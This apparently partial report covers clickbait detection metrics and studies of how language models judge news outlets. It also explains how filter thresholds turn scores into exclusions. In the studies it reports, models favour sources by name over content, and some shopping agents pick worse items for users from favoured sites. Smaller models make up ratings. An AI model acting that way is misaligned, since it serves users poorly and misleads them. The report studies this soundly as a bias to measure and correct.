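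A narrower definition seems to help annotators agree. Mordecki and colleagues reached agreement of 0.825 on 3,500 Spanish-language tweets from 18 outlets, none of them sorted by reputation. However, two of their three annotators had written the definition, and all three discussed their differences on the first 100 tweets before continuing. The result shows that people who have adopted the withholding definition can apply it consistently, but not that readers would adopt it.

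When workers are this divided, one of them can decide the label. Suppose five workers rate the Courier's pool headline 0, 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 1. The average is 0.53, so a researcher who counts 0.5 or more as clickbait would label the headline clickbait. If one worker changes a 2/3 to 1/3, the average drops to 0.47 and the label changes.

The corpus's own yes-or-no label depends on the majority of annotators, not the average rating. Webis, the research group that publishes the corpus, reports that a majority judged 9,276 of the tweets, or 24%, to be clickbait. *Clickbait Detection in Tweets Using Self-attentive Network* (Zhou, 2017) gives the rule as a formula, under which a tweet is not clickbait if more annotators chose the lower two grades than the upper two. The pool headline's label also flips under this rule, from three votes out of five to two, but the two rules give different labels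 for other sets of ratings.

| Five ratings | Average | Label with a 0.5 cut-off on the average | Label by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1 | 0.53 | Clickbait | Clickbait |
| 0, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 0.47 | Not clickbait | Not clickbait |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1 | 0.60 | Clickbait | Not clickbait |
| 0, 0, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 0.40 | Not clickbait | Clickbait |

Unlike a majority vote, averaging gives more weight to people with strong feelings. Papers don't always describe the same rule. *Fishing for Clickbaits in Social Images and Texts* (2017) defines clickbait as posts with an average score of 0.5 or more. But it reports the same ratio of clickbait to other posts as Zhou, 1 to 3.10, so its labels probably came from a majority vote.

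Chawla and colleagues used a version of the corpus with 15,536 clickbait posts, far more than the 9,276 that the majority rule produces in the whole collection, so their 94.39% accuracy can't be compared with scores based on the standard labels.

### What ClickGuard's 91% means

A different system, also called ClickGuard, is a browser extension from Warsaw University of Technology. It puts a coloured badge beside headlines in search results. When the reader opens an article, it shows a percentage and a short summary that gives away the answer. Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues (2026) describe in *ClickGuard* how it calculates the percentage. An OpenAI model turns each headline into 1,000 numbers that represent its meaning. The extension adds 15 measures of style, such as the share of very common words and the use of superlatives, "you" and attention-grabbing punctuation. The team also devised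 a "baitness" score, which combines eye-catching features such as capitals and numerals with patterns that provoke curiosity. A classifier made of many small decision trees then converts all this into a probability that the headline is clickbait.

The team tested the classifier on 4,000 headlines that it had not seen in training.

| | Classifier flagged it | Classifier passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled clickbait | 1,785 | 208 |
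| Labelled not clickbait | 150 | 1,857 |

Precision is the share of flagged headlines that carry the clickbait label, here 1,785 out of 1,935, or 92.2%. Recall is the share of labelled clickbait that the classifier flagged, 1,785 out of 1,993, or 89.6%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ClickGuard's F1 is 0.909, the "91%" in the paper's summary. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a classifier can't get a good score by flagging everything or only the most blatant cases. Accuracy is easier to inflate. On the Webis corpus, a program that flagged no tweets would be about 76% accurate, but its F1 would be 0.

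The style measures helped. *Click It or Leave It*, a companion paper by Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues (2026), reports an F1 of 0.864 for a classifier that used only OpenAI's representation of meaning. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given a few examples and no further training, scored 0.84.

But the 91% depends on the mix of headlines. Half of the headlines in the experiment were clickbait, compared with about a quarter of the Webis tweets. If ClickGuard made errors at the same rates on 10,000 headlines of which 2,400 were clickbait, it would correctly flag about 2,150 and wrongly flag about 570. Its precision would fall to 79% and its F1 to 0.84.

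The score also depends on where the labels came from. Michaluk and colleagues drew their headlines from three collections. One, with 32,000 headlines, made up about 35% of the total before they balanced the classes. Its clickbait came from BuzzFeed, Upworthy and ViralNova, and they list its collection method as undocumented. They split the pooled headlines into training and test sets with the same proportion of clickbait in each, but did not reserve any outlets for the test. If the classifier learned to recognise BuzzFeed's style, that would have raised its test score. Testing it on outlets absent from the training data would be fairer.

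Scores on the Webis corpus are much lower. Zhou won the 2017 competition with an F1 of 0.683, and Mordecki and colleagues cite 0.74 as the best result since. Potthast and Hagen contrast the competition's scores with figures of around 0.95 on datasets sorted by outlet. The classifiers tested on Webis had a harder task, so their lower scores don't mean they are worse. Some of their "errors" must be headlines like the Courier's, where a single worker's vote decided the label.

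F1 measures how well a classifier agrees with its labels, whatever those labels are. Two teams could label the same thousand headlines, one by whether they withhold information and the other by whether the wording is emotional, and each could train a classifier that scores an F1 of 0.91 against its own labels. The first classifier would flag "Council decides future of Millbrook pool" because it withholds the decision, and the second would pass it. A news app can't use the scores to choose between them. It has to choose a definition of clickbait first, on grounds such as what its readers want or what is fair to publishers.

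Asking readers to set the standard is difficult because they disagree about which headlines to block. Chakraborty and colleagues had 12 regular news readers mark which of 200 clickbait headlines they would like to block. On average, two readers agreed on only 15% of the headlines that either wanted to block. At that rate, two readers who each blocked 40 headlines would have about ten in common, compared with an average of eight if they had picked at random.

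### Croatian headlines

Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes You CLIC*, sampled headlines that Croatian outlets, from mainstream to fringe, published on 25 random dates between 2000 and 2024. Instead of sorting the headlines by outlet reputation, they had five volunteers judge each one without seeing the article, since many people read only the headline. The volunteers therefore couldn't apply any definition of clickbait that depends on whether the article delivers what the headline promises. The team concedes that a sensational but accurate headline may have received the wrong label as a result.

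The volunteers called 1,536 of 2,907 headlines clickbait, or 53%, slightly more than the "nearly half" in the paper's abstract. The share hardly changed over the years. It is more than twice the share in the Webis corpus, but the Croatian volunteers may have been stricter, so the comparison doesn't show that Croatian newspapers use clickbait twice as often. The volunteers' kappa was 0.53, between the Webis workers' and the Spanish team's.

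The best classifier was BERTić, a fairly small language model that other researchers had built for Croatian and neighbouring languages. The team fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on their own labelled headlines, and it reached an F1 of 0.78. The general models received only written instructions, with or without examples, and none scored above 0.73. The test set had only about 290 headlines, so chance could account for part of that gap. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the largest general model in the comparison, dates from early 2025, and its successors are far more capable. They might close the gap, though greater capability doesn't give a model information about which headlines these volunteers considered clickbait.

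Given only an English instruction to identify clickbait, GPT-4.1 got an F1 score of 0.60. Adding a definition lowered the score to 0.43, while adding examples raised it to 0.68. One plausible reason is that the volunteers weren't really applying the written definition, and the examples conveyed their habits better. Even 0.68 is unimpressive. If the team calculated F1 for the clickbait class, as researchers usually do, a program that always answered "clickbait" would score about 0.7.

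The general models tended to mistake dramatic-looking factual headlines for clickbait, including the one about Niko Kovač and another reporting that five American soldiers had died in Iraq within 24 hours. They also tended to pass calm, serious headlines that left out context, such as "He didn't need an editor. He knew everything about writing." They responded to style, whereas the volunteers had often responded to missing information. The pool headline is also calm, so models like these might let it through for the wrong reason. Anđelić and colleagues warn that a deployed system could suppress real journalism by mistaking it for clickbait. This could happen to a report of war deaths like the one from Iraq.

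If a classifier were uncertain about the same headlines that people disagree on, a filter could send those headlines to an editor. The team checked whether the headlines that divided the volunteers were also hard for BERTić to learn during training, and found no such pattern.

### Naming the tactic

A publisher learns very little about what to change from a "clickbait" label. Nofar, Portal and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution*, tried to make the classifier more specific. They rewrote real news headlines using a fixed catalogue of tactics, such as exaggeration, curiosity gaps and emotional triggers. Their system first classifies a headline as clickbait or not, then uses a second classifier to identify the tactics in it.

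In this design, "Council votes to close Millbrook pool" might become "You won't believe what the council just did to Millbrook pool". Both versions cover the same event and come from the same outlet's headline, so a model can't tell them apart by topic or source. That removes much of the confusion in the 2016 data, but a model might instead learn to recognise how the headlines were rewritten and then fail on headlines that human editors wrote.

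Naming the tactic also shows which definition of clickbait was chosen. If the Courier learns that a filter flagged the headline for a curiosity gap, the editor can add the result of the vote or argue that local readers already know it. The researchers still decided which tactics to put in the catalogue, so a newspaper that considers question headlines respectable would have to raise its objection with them.

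### From one language to another

Developers tend to be optimistic about moving their classifiers between languages. Chakraborty and colleagues thought theirs could "easily be extended", and Michaluk and colleagues expect ClickGuard would need only minor adjustments to its style measures and some further training. Neither team tested this. A count of capitals means something different in a language that capitalises every noun, as does a count of the word "you" in a language that usually drops the pronoun.

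The Croatian experiments give a little direct evidence that familiarity with the language helped. After fine-tuning on the same headlines, BERTić scored 0.78 and a version of BERT trained on many languages scored 0.71. The language of the instructions mattered too. Mistral 7B, a small general model, scored 0.66 when the team asked in English whether the Croatian headlines were clickbait, and 0.42 when they asked in Croatian.

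## How language models judge news sources

A developer who asks a language model to judge outlets or articles, instead of collecting labels, may not define "reliable" or "better". The model's judgments then depend on its training text, which includes a lot of writing about news outlets.

Developers who have a standard for judging news sources can give it to the model. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* turns the criteria that professional fact-checkers apply to outlets into prompts for language models. Other teams have left the standard out to see how the models judge outlets without one.

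### Rating outlets from their homepages

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, asked six models to classify news outlets as reliable or unreliable. They started with 7,715 English-language sites that NewsGuard had rated, downloaded the homepages that still worked, and stripped out almost everything except the text. They gave each model one homepage at a time, with no examples and no definition of reliability. The final comparison covered 2,286 outlets, of which NewsGuard rated 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

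The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it rated unreliable, depending on the model. They had more trouble with reliable outlets. GPT-4o mini called 32% of them unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. The team's preprint, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), covered only three models and 2,302 outlets, and put GPT-4o mini's error rate at 33%.

Nearly half the outlets in this test were unreliable, probably a much higher share than most news filters encounter. Suppose a filter collects from 1,000 outlets, 900 of which NewsGuard would rate reliable. At the same error rate, GPT-4o mini would wrongly flag 288 of those 900. Even if it caught 97 of the 100 unreliable outlets, about three-quarters of the outlets it flagged would be reliable by NewsGuard's standard.

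Some of the disagreement must come from the information available to the models. A homepage may not show who owns a site or how it handles corrections, and NewsGuard gives points for both. Allowing only two answers, "reliable" and "unreliable", also made outlets of medium credibility hard to classify. Media Bias/Fact Check had rated 916 of the same outlets as low, medium or high in credibility, and the models often classified more than 90% of the low and high groups correctly. But GPT-4o mini called 75% of the medium group unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split that group almost evenly. The threshold for "reliable" differed from model to model, and nobody had chosen it.

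The models also misjudged reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues compared groups of equal size by repeatedly drawing 40 outlets at random from each combination of leaning and NewsGuard rating. They suggest that extremist language and misinformation often occurred together in the training text, so the models gave lower ratings to reliable right-leaning outlets that used some of the same vocabulary. They don't conclude that the models favour a party.

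The models also listed words from each homepage that had supposedly determined their verdict. For unreliable sites these often included "trump", "biden" and "deep state", whereas for reliable sites GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick often gave "local news". A model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, so these lists are fairly weak evidence of how the models judge sites or whether they would favor the Millbrook Courier.

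### Rating outlets from their names

When Loru and colleagues gave the models only an outlet's web address, the results were nearly as good. Gemini's F1 score was 0.78, compared with 0.86 with the homepage, and GPT-4o mini's was 0.77, compared with 0.79. The homepage therefore added almost nothing to what GPT-4o mini had already learned about the outlets in training.

Asking a language model to rate a news outlet works only if the model's training text contained enough about the outlet. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs Left, right, and center*, gave GPT-4 the addresses of 5,877 news sites and asked for each one's political leaning, allowing it to decline. Its ratings correlated with Media Bias/Fact Check's at 0.89, but it declined to rate about two-thirds of the sites. It was more likely to decline if a site was unpopular, and its agreement with Media Bias/Fact Check was weakest for the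 least popular quarter of sites.

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models could rate most of the outlets, but the larger ones refused more often. Overall, the models' ratings agreed only moderately with those of human experts. An early version of the study, summarised by Hernandes and Corsi, found a correlation of 0.54 between GPT's ratings of more than 7,000 sites and combined expert ratings. That is about the middle of the range of correlations between the rating organisations themselves.

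In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam also tested nine models from those three companies on the country's 20 most popular outlets. The larger models often refused to rate outlets for lack of information, and the smaller ones were more likely to make things up. If models have this much trouble with popular national outlets, they are unlikely to give the Courier a meaningful rating.

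A model should refuse to rate an outlet it knows nothing about, but the developer still has to decide what the filter does with that outlet. If the software treats a missing rating as a low one, it will drop the outlet because nobody on the web has written about it. An invented rating may be worse, because in a database it looks the same as one based on the outlet's actual record.

### Closer to the raters than to readers

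Loru and colleagues also built software agents on the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash and compared them with 50 Italian speakers who had no special expertise. Each person and agent chose five of six criteria and ranked them, looked at an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and then decided whether the outlet was reliable.

The agents and the volunteers both assessed the same 27 outlets. The agents identified every outlet that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but again rejected many that it considers reliable. The volunteers' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The agents rejected 77% of the outlets that the volunteers accepted.

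Nearly everyone, including the agents, put factual accuracy first. The agents also consistently ranked transparency about ownership among the top three criteria, while the volunteers rarely chose it and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. The agents' priorities looked more like a rating firm's than a reader's, though there were too few outlets and volunteers for the exact percentages to be reliable.

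A larger comparison had similar results. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) had three models rate 27 American and 20 German outlets, then compared the results with Media Bias/Fact Check's expert ratings and with public surveys broken down by political camp. The models agreed consistently with the experts and less with the public. Among the public, their ratings of American outlets were closest to those of the centre-left.

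The models may have seen the experts' ratings during training. Wenzel Neves and colleagues searched the models' explanations for the names of the study's data sources. They found at least one in 1.8% of the explanations from GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model, most often Media Bias/Fact Check. The ratings' influence could be larger than this, since a model can reproduce a rating without naming its source. As with the Iffy index, a model's agreement with Media Bias/Fact Check is therefore weak evidence for those ratings. A company that uses a language model to avoid picking a rating firm may get a rough copy of the firms' judgments anyway, without their written reasons or any way for an outlet to reply.

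### The same story under different names

A model that can rate outlets might still ignore their names when comparing actual articles. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models for source preference, a model's tendency to choose an item because of the outlet named on it when the content is the same. Two were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and the others were fairly small models from Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

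They had a ChatGPT model write 25 pairs of short news stories. The two stories in a pair covered the same event in different words, such as a Macklemore concert in Chicago that ended early because of rain. The team attached outlet names to the stories and asked each model which one it would rather publish on the basis of journalistic standards. The names came from 60 outlets, 20 each from the left, the centre and the right. Every outlet met every other an equal number of times, and the team controlled for the order of the two stories. An outlet's score was simply

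preference percentage = 100 × comparisons won / comparisons entered

If a model's choices depended only on the text, every outlet would win about half of its comparisons, and the standard deviation of the 60 win percentages would be close to 0. If a model always chose the outlet ranked higher on one fixed list, the standard deviation would be about 29. It was 18 for GPT-4.1 mini and 21 for Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model, so the name on the story made a considerable difference. A DeepSeek version of Llama had the weakest preferences, with a standard deviation of 4.

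Khan and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two outlets had better standards, without showing any articles. Nine of the twelve models scored above 26, which is close to following a fixed list. But a model's direct answers didn't reliably match its choices between articles. When the team replaced outlet names with follower counts on X, GPT-4.1 mini seemed to favour outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher counts when it chose between stories. A company therefore can't learn which sources its filter prefers by asking the model.

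Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to favour the same outlets. Khan and colleagues suspect the models agree because they learned from much of the same web text. They tested whether the rankings could be explained by how often each outlet's name appeared in the same document as "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. The counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high.

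The form of a source's name also affected the models' preferences. GPT-4.1 nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53% when given the X handle @apfactcheck. In general, the models treated similar-looking names as the same outlet, and Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this.

### Swapping the labels on real news

Real articles about an event differ in much more than wording. Khan and colleagues therefore collected stories from AllSides, a site that places articles by left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets side by side. According to the main text, the dataset covers 3,855 events with three articles each, but an appendix gives 3,855 as the number of articles. For each event, the models had to choose one of the three articles to publish.

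The team ran this test under six conditions. In one, the models saw the articles' titles and texts without the outlets' names, and in another they saw the names as well. A third condition added an instruction not to be biased. In the remaining three, the team swapped outlet names between articles of different leanings, so a right-leaning article might appear under a left-leaning outlet's name, or the reverse.

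Swapping outlet names between articles is necessary because an outlet's name normally appears with its own reporting. If a model often chooses the Guardian's articles, the reason may be the reporting or the name. Hiding the names helps, but an article's style or its references to "our reporter" can still reveal the publisher. Swapping the names shows whether the model's choices change when the same text is attributed to an outlet with a different reputation.

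Suppose a model makes 100 choices with the real names and another 100 after a left–right swap, with these invented results:

| | Chose the left-leaning outlet's text | Chose the centrist text | Chose the right-leaning outlet's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real names | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Left and right names exchanged | 30 | 30 | 40 |

On average, the model chose the left-leaning text 40 times and the right-leaning text 30 times, a gap of 10 due to the texts. It chose the article with the left-leaning name 45 times on average (50 and 40) and the one with the right-leaning name 25 times (20 and 30), a gap of 20 due to the names. The names therefore had twice as much effect as the texts. The second row would be identical to the first if only the text mattered, and would have the 50 and the 20 swapped if only the name mattered.

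In the experiment, swapping the source names substantially changed which articles most of the larger models chose. Right-leaning articles were chosen more often under left-leaning or centrist names. The texts, or clues in them, also had some influence, since Khan and colleagues describe the names as adding to a skew against right-leaning articles. The smaller models chose more evenly in every condition.

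A model that recommends mostly left-leaning news might favour left-wing arguments, or it might favour the New York Times and the BBC whatever they print. A company could reduce a preference for particular outlets by hiding their names, but this would do much less to reduce a preference for left-wing arguments.

A weakness of this method is that a Breitbart article doesn't read like a New York Times article, so a model might react to the mismatch as well as to the new name. Models also showed clear source preferences with the synthetic stories, which avoid this problem, so the mismatch is unlikely to explain the whole result.

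### A masthead on a screenshot

Some models read web pages as images. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) tested vision-language models, which process both images and text, on screenshots of six short articles about dull subjects such as infrastructure and public health. Each article had eight versions, each with a different outlet's masthead.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they studied most closely, they asked "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" and compared the model's internal scores for "Yes" and "No". The difference between the two scores is a log-odds value, x, and

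probability of "Yes" rather than "No" = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The New York Times masthead scored +6.32 and the National Enquirer's scored −4.59, which means the model would answer "Yes" about 99.8% of the time for the Times and 1% for the Enquirer. The model's ranking of the eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's, but with so few outlets the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. The ranking was similar when the model saw only the logo, with the name hidden.

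Some of the difference may come from layout rather than the masthead. Liao and Cao placed the four respected outlets on a broadsheet layout and the other four on a tabloid one, and found that the broadsheet layout raised the model's credibility rating of a page. But the four tabloids shared a layout, and their scores still ranged from +1.48 for the Daily Mail to −4.59 for the Enquirer.

Liao and Cao then wrote two articles from the same facts, one well sourced and one with warning signs, and found that the outlet's identity had about 1.8 times as much effect as the content. They call this an override, which seems too strong for this part of the experiment because the question was about the news source rather than the article. A person who saw a badly sourced article under the Reuters masthead might also call Reuters trustworthy.

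The experiments offer unusually direct evidence of where the judgment forms. The researchers copied the model's internal activity from a run with one outlet's name into a run with another's, one layer at a time. Copying the early layers hardly changed the answer, but the effect began abruptly about two-thirds of the way through the network. A second model from a different developer showed the same pattern. Although the test question was about the source, this is good evidence that the models store something like a credibility score for each outlet and use it in their answers.

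### What newer models do

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested twelve much newer models in October, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models worked as agents that searched the web and selected products, hotels or academic papers for a user, but the study did not test news.

The team compared items that met the same requirements but came from different sites, and rotated the search results so that each item appeared once in every position. All twelve models still favoured some sites over others. For example, all preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target.

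These preferences could lead an agent to choose a worse item. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a disfavored one, the agent typically chose the worse item 68% of the time, compared with 2% when the sites were the other way round.

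Song and colleagues also swapped the site names on pairs of equally suitable items. Every model chose products, hotels and papers more often when they carried a preferred site's name. The increase ranged from 14 to 27 percentage points for GPT-5.6-Luna, and the largest increase for any model was 65 points.

| Study | Models tested | What the models judged |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandes and Corsi | GPT-4 | Outlets' political leaning, from web addresses |
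| Yang and Menczer | Nine from OpenAI, Google and Meta | Outlets' credibility, from their names |
| Loru and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3, Mistral Large 2 | Outlets' reliability, from homepages |
| Wenzel Neves and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-OSS 120B | Outlets' credibility and leaning, from their names |
| Khan and colleagues | Twelve, including GPT-4.1 mini, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B | News stories, academic papers, products and sellers |
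| Liao and Cao | Seven vision-language models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Screenshots of news articles |
| Song and colleagues | Twelve, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash | Products, hotels and academic papers |

None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026, so how those models treat news outlets is uncertain. There is little reason to expect source preference to have disappeared. Khan and colleagues and Liao and Cao found that it was generally stronger in larger models, and Song and colleagues found that it was stronger in newer Qwen and Llama models than in older ones. However, a more capable model may be better at detecting when an article contradicts its outlet's reputation.

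Studies of finished products can't settle whether a language model itself favors certain news sources. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search products with Google and Bing. ChatGPT, then running a version of GPT-5, cited Reuters and the Associated Press more often than the ordinary search engines listed them. The difference could come from a bias in the model, but it could also come from the search index or from which publishers allow access, as with the Guardian's prominence in ChatGPT and the BBC's absence.

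### Telling a model to ignore the name

In the AllSides experiment, Khan and colleagues tried to reduce the model's preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets by telling it to consider only the quality of the article. The instruction, which began "Do not be swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources", did little to reduce the preference and sometimes increased it.

The models could follow other instructions about how to choose. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time with no guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price. That instruction gave the model a criterion to apply, whereas the one about bias required it to disregard something it had already read. A model may be unable to detect how much a name has affected its choice, and so unable to correct for it.

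Song and colleagues found a similar difference in shopping. Telling the agents that a site's address had nothing to do with its prices hardly changed their choices, but telling them that the less favoured shop was usually cheap shifted their choices by 7 to 23 percentage points. Adding the same suitable price to both products also weakened the preference in all five models tested, which suggests that the models had been using the shop's reputation to guess the missing price.

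But prompts don't always fail. Liao and Cao directly adjusted their model's internal activity, which reduced its reliance on the masthead by 41%, and they report that a prompt designed to counter the bias reduced it further. Khan and colleagues tested only one such instruction, so other wording might work, but their result shows that a company can't assume its filter is even-handed just because it was instructed to be. If the company wants the model to judge only the text, removing the source's name is safer, though it should still test whether the model's choices change.

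### A track record or a reputation

Hiding the outlet's name also removes information. A news article rarely contains enough evidence for a reader to check it, so it's sensible to consider how often the outlet has been right before. According to Scientific American, people also bring expectations about the outlet when they judge a headline, including whether it has a history of careful reporting. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether source preferences are desirable, while Liao and Cao consider the preferences they found mostly justified.

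A track record should count for less as the article itself provides more evidence. Suppose 95% of one newspaper's reports are accurate and 70% of another's. If their reports on an event look equally good, the first paper's is the better choice, because the odds that it is accurate are 19 to 1, compared with about 2.3 to 1 for the second. But suppose the second paper's report links to the official minutes, and the first paper's adds no evidence either way. If accurate reports contain such a link ten times as often as inaccurate ones, the odds for the second report rise to about 23 to 1, making it the better choice.

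The models' preferences are often a decent first estimate of how reliable a news outlet is likely to be. They match expert ratings fairly well, especially for the worst outlets, but they also contain errors that a reader wouldn't notice from a single recommendation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, whereas Media Bias/Fact Check ranks the Mirror higher, and the models in Loru and colleagues' study rated reliable right-leaning outlets too harshly.

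There is less evidence that the models properly update their judgment of an article when they read it. Song and colleagues' agents often chose a worse item from a favoured site, although the site's reputation may have been evidence about a price they couldn't see. The models' behaviour in Khan and colleagues' study is harder to justify, because the prompt described a good article as "well-written, informative, and unbiased". The models could judge most of that from the text, and an outlet's past accuracy doesn't make a particular paragraph better written.

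Song and colleagues trained three models on pairs of products labelled with the names of invented shops. When one shop supplied the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models later chose that shop's products 70% to 75% of the time over equally good ones from another invented shop. Before the training, they had chosen each about half the time. The models had learned something true about the training data, then applied it to choices where it didn't help. If news preferences form in a similar way, a model's preference for a source can reflect that source's real track record and also take the place of reading the article.

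Models with strong preferences tend to favour the same outlets, so a publisher that does badly with one filter may also do badly with competing filters.

Nobody has yet run these label experiments on an outlet like the Courier. All 60 of the outlets Khan and colleagues tested are well known. But their results for academic papers suggest what a good filter might do. GPT-4.1 mini and the other models took a journal's field into account. The New England Journal of Medicine won 96% of comparisons when the papers were about medicine and 19% when they were about computer vision. The effect was weaker for news, perhaps because most of the outlets cover every subject. A model that made the same kind of adjustment for place would rank the Courier above the New York Times on the Millbrook council. That would require information about the Courier's years of reporting on the council, which the model's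 training text may not mention at all.

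## How a quality score becomes an exclusion

A filter excludes an article when its score crosses a threshold, which someone has to choose. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and a classifier can't learn that from labelled headlines.

### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that an article is low quality, a the cost of wrongly excluding a good article, and b the cost of showing a bad one. Excluding the article is a mistake only if it is good, so the expected cost of excluding it is (1 − p)a. Showing it is a mistake only if it is bad, so the expected cost of showing it is pb. Exclusion is the cheaper choice when

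pb > (1 − p)a, or p > a / (a + b)

The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, 0.8 if losing a good article is four times as bad as showing a bad one, and 0.2 if the reverse is true.

Only the ratio of a to b matters, and every threshold implies one. A company that sets its threshold at 0.6 excludes the Courier's pool headline, which scored 0.64, and treats losing a good article as 1.5 times as bad as letting a piece of clickbait through. A company that sets it at 0.7 keeps the headline and treats losing a good article as about 2.3 times as bad. An engineer who picks the threshold with the best F1 score also sets this ratio, perhaps without noticing.

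The rule works only if p is a true probability. Suppose half of the headlines in the classifier's training data were clickbait, but only a tenth of those in the feed are. Its scores will then be too high. If the two sets of headlines don't differ in any other way, correcting the scores means dividing the odds that the Courier's headline is clickbait by nine, which lowers the headline's score from 0.64 to about 0.16. The headline would then pass at any threshold mentioned so far.

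Using the same a for every article is also crude, because missing the pool closure matters more to a Millbrook resident than missing a story about an actor's holiday. A filter could use a higher threshold for council news or health warnings, but the company would have to decide which subjects matter, much as an editor does.

### Whose costs count

The company usually sets the threshold, and it hears far more about clickbait it lets through than about stories it wrongly excludes, such as the pool story. Readers can report clickbait, hide it or close the app, but they can't report a story they never see.

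*Google Discover Combats AI Slop With Search Signals* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces a Google slide about what happened after Discover adopted signals from Google Search to detect AI slop: "user feedback reports and negative card interactions decreased substantially". Readers were probably seeing less that annoyed them, but the same decrease could have occurred if the filter had also removed thousands of good articles.

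Publishers notice false exclusions because they lose traffic. PPC Land (2026) cites an analysis of more than 400 news publishers in which Discover's share of their Google traffic had reached 68% by the end of 2025. But publishers' losses are a poor measure of the harm to readers. If a filter drops one of 50 reports on an election, the publisher loses clicks but readers lose almost nothing. If it drops the only report on the Millbrook pool, residents also miss the news, and the council may face fewer objections.

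### When most articles are good

Suppose a filter collects 1,000 articles, of which 100 are clickbait. Its classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900.

| | Removed | Shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good articles | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A third of the removed articles were good, although the classifier correctly kept 95% of good articles. Good articles outnumbered bad ones nine to one, so even a low error rate excluded many of them. The filter did reduce the share of clickbait in readers' feeds from 10% to 1.2%.

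Whether that justifies losing 45 good articles again depends on a and b. The filter's mistakes do 45a + 10b of harm, whereas showing everything would do 100b, so the filter is an improvement only if a is less than twice b. If a company considers losing a good article four times as bad as showing clickbait, this filter is worse than no filter (190 compared with 100, taking b as 1), and the company should raise the threshold.

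The same error rates produce a higher share of mistaken exclusions for a careful newspaper. If only 10 of its 1,000 articles are clickbait, the classifier removes 9 of those and about 50 good ones, so about 85% of the newspaper's exclusions are mistakes. For a site where half of the articles are clickbait, about 5% of exclusions are mistakes.

### Demotion, labels and rewriting

A filter can do other things with a high-scoring article besides excluding it.

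| Action | Effect on clickbait | Effect on a good article flagged by mistake | Who could notice the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | No reader sees it | No reader sees it | The publisher, from its traffic |
| Demotion | Fewer readers see it | Fewer readers see it | The publisher, and readers who scroll far enough |
| Label | Readers can avoid it | Readers may distrust it | Anyone who opens the article |
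| Rewritten headline | Readers get the missing fact | It loses its own headline and may gain an error | Anyone who compares the headline with the article |

Demotion is not always the best compromise for doubtful cases. Suppose it cuts an article's audience by 80%. If harm is proportional to the number of readers, demotion prevents 80% of the harm from clickbait and does 80% of the damage of a false exclusion. The 80% cancels out, so the threshold stays at a/(a + b). Above that threshold, demoting an article is better than leaving it alone, but excluding it is better still.

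Demotion makes more sense if the first few readers matter most. If 200 Millbrook residents see the pool story instead of 1,000, those 200 can still tell their neighbours or go to the council meeting. A demoted article also still attracts some clicks and reports, which may show the company that the filter was wrong.

A wrong label does less damage than a wrong exclusion, so a label can have a lower threshold. With a = 4 and b = 1, suppose a wrong label does a tenth as much damage as a wrong exclusion (0.4) and a correct label prevents half the harm of clickbait (0.5). The threshold for a label is then 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or about 0.44. The threshold for exclusion rises from 0.8 to about 0.88, because exclusion now has to be better than a label instead of better than doing nothing. The pool headline, at 0.64, would get a label and stay in the feed. The Warsaw team's ClickGuard extension uses coloured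 badges as labels in this way, but readers have to install the extension first.

### Facebook's demotions

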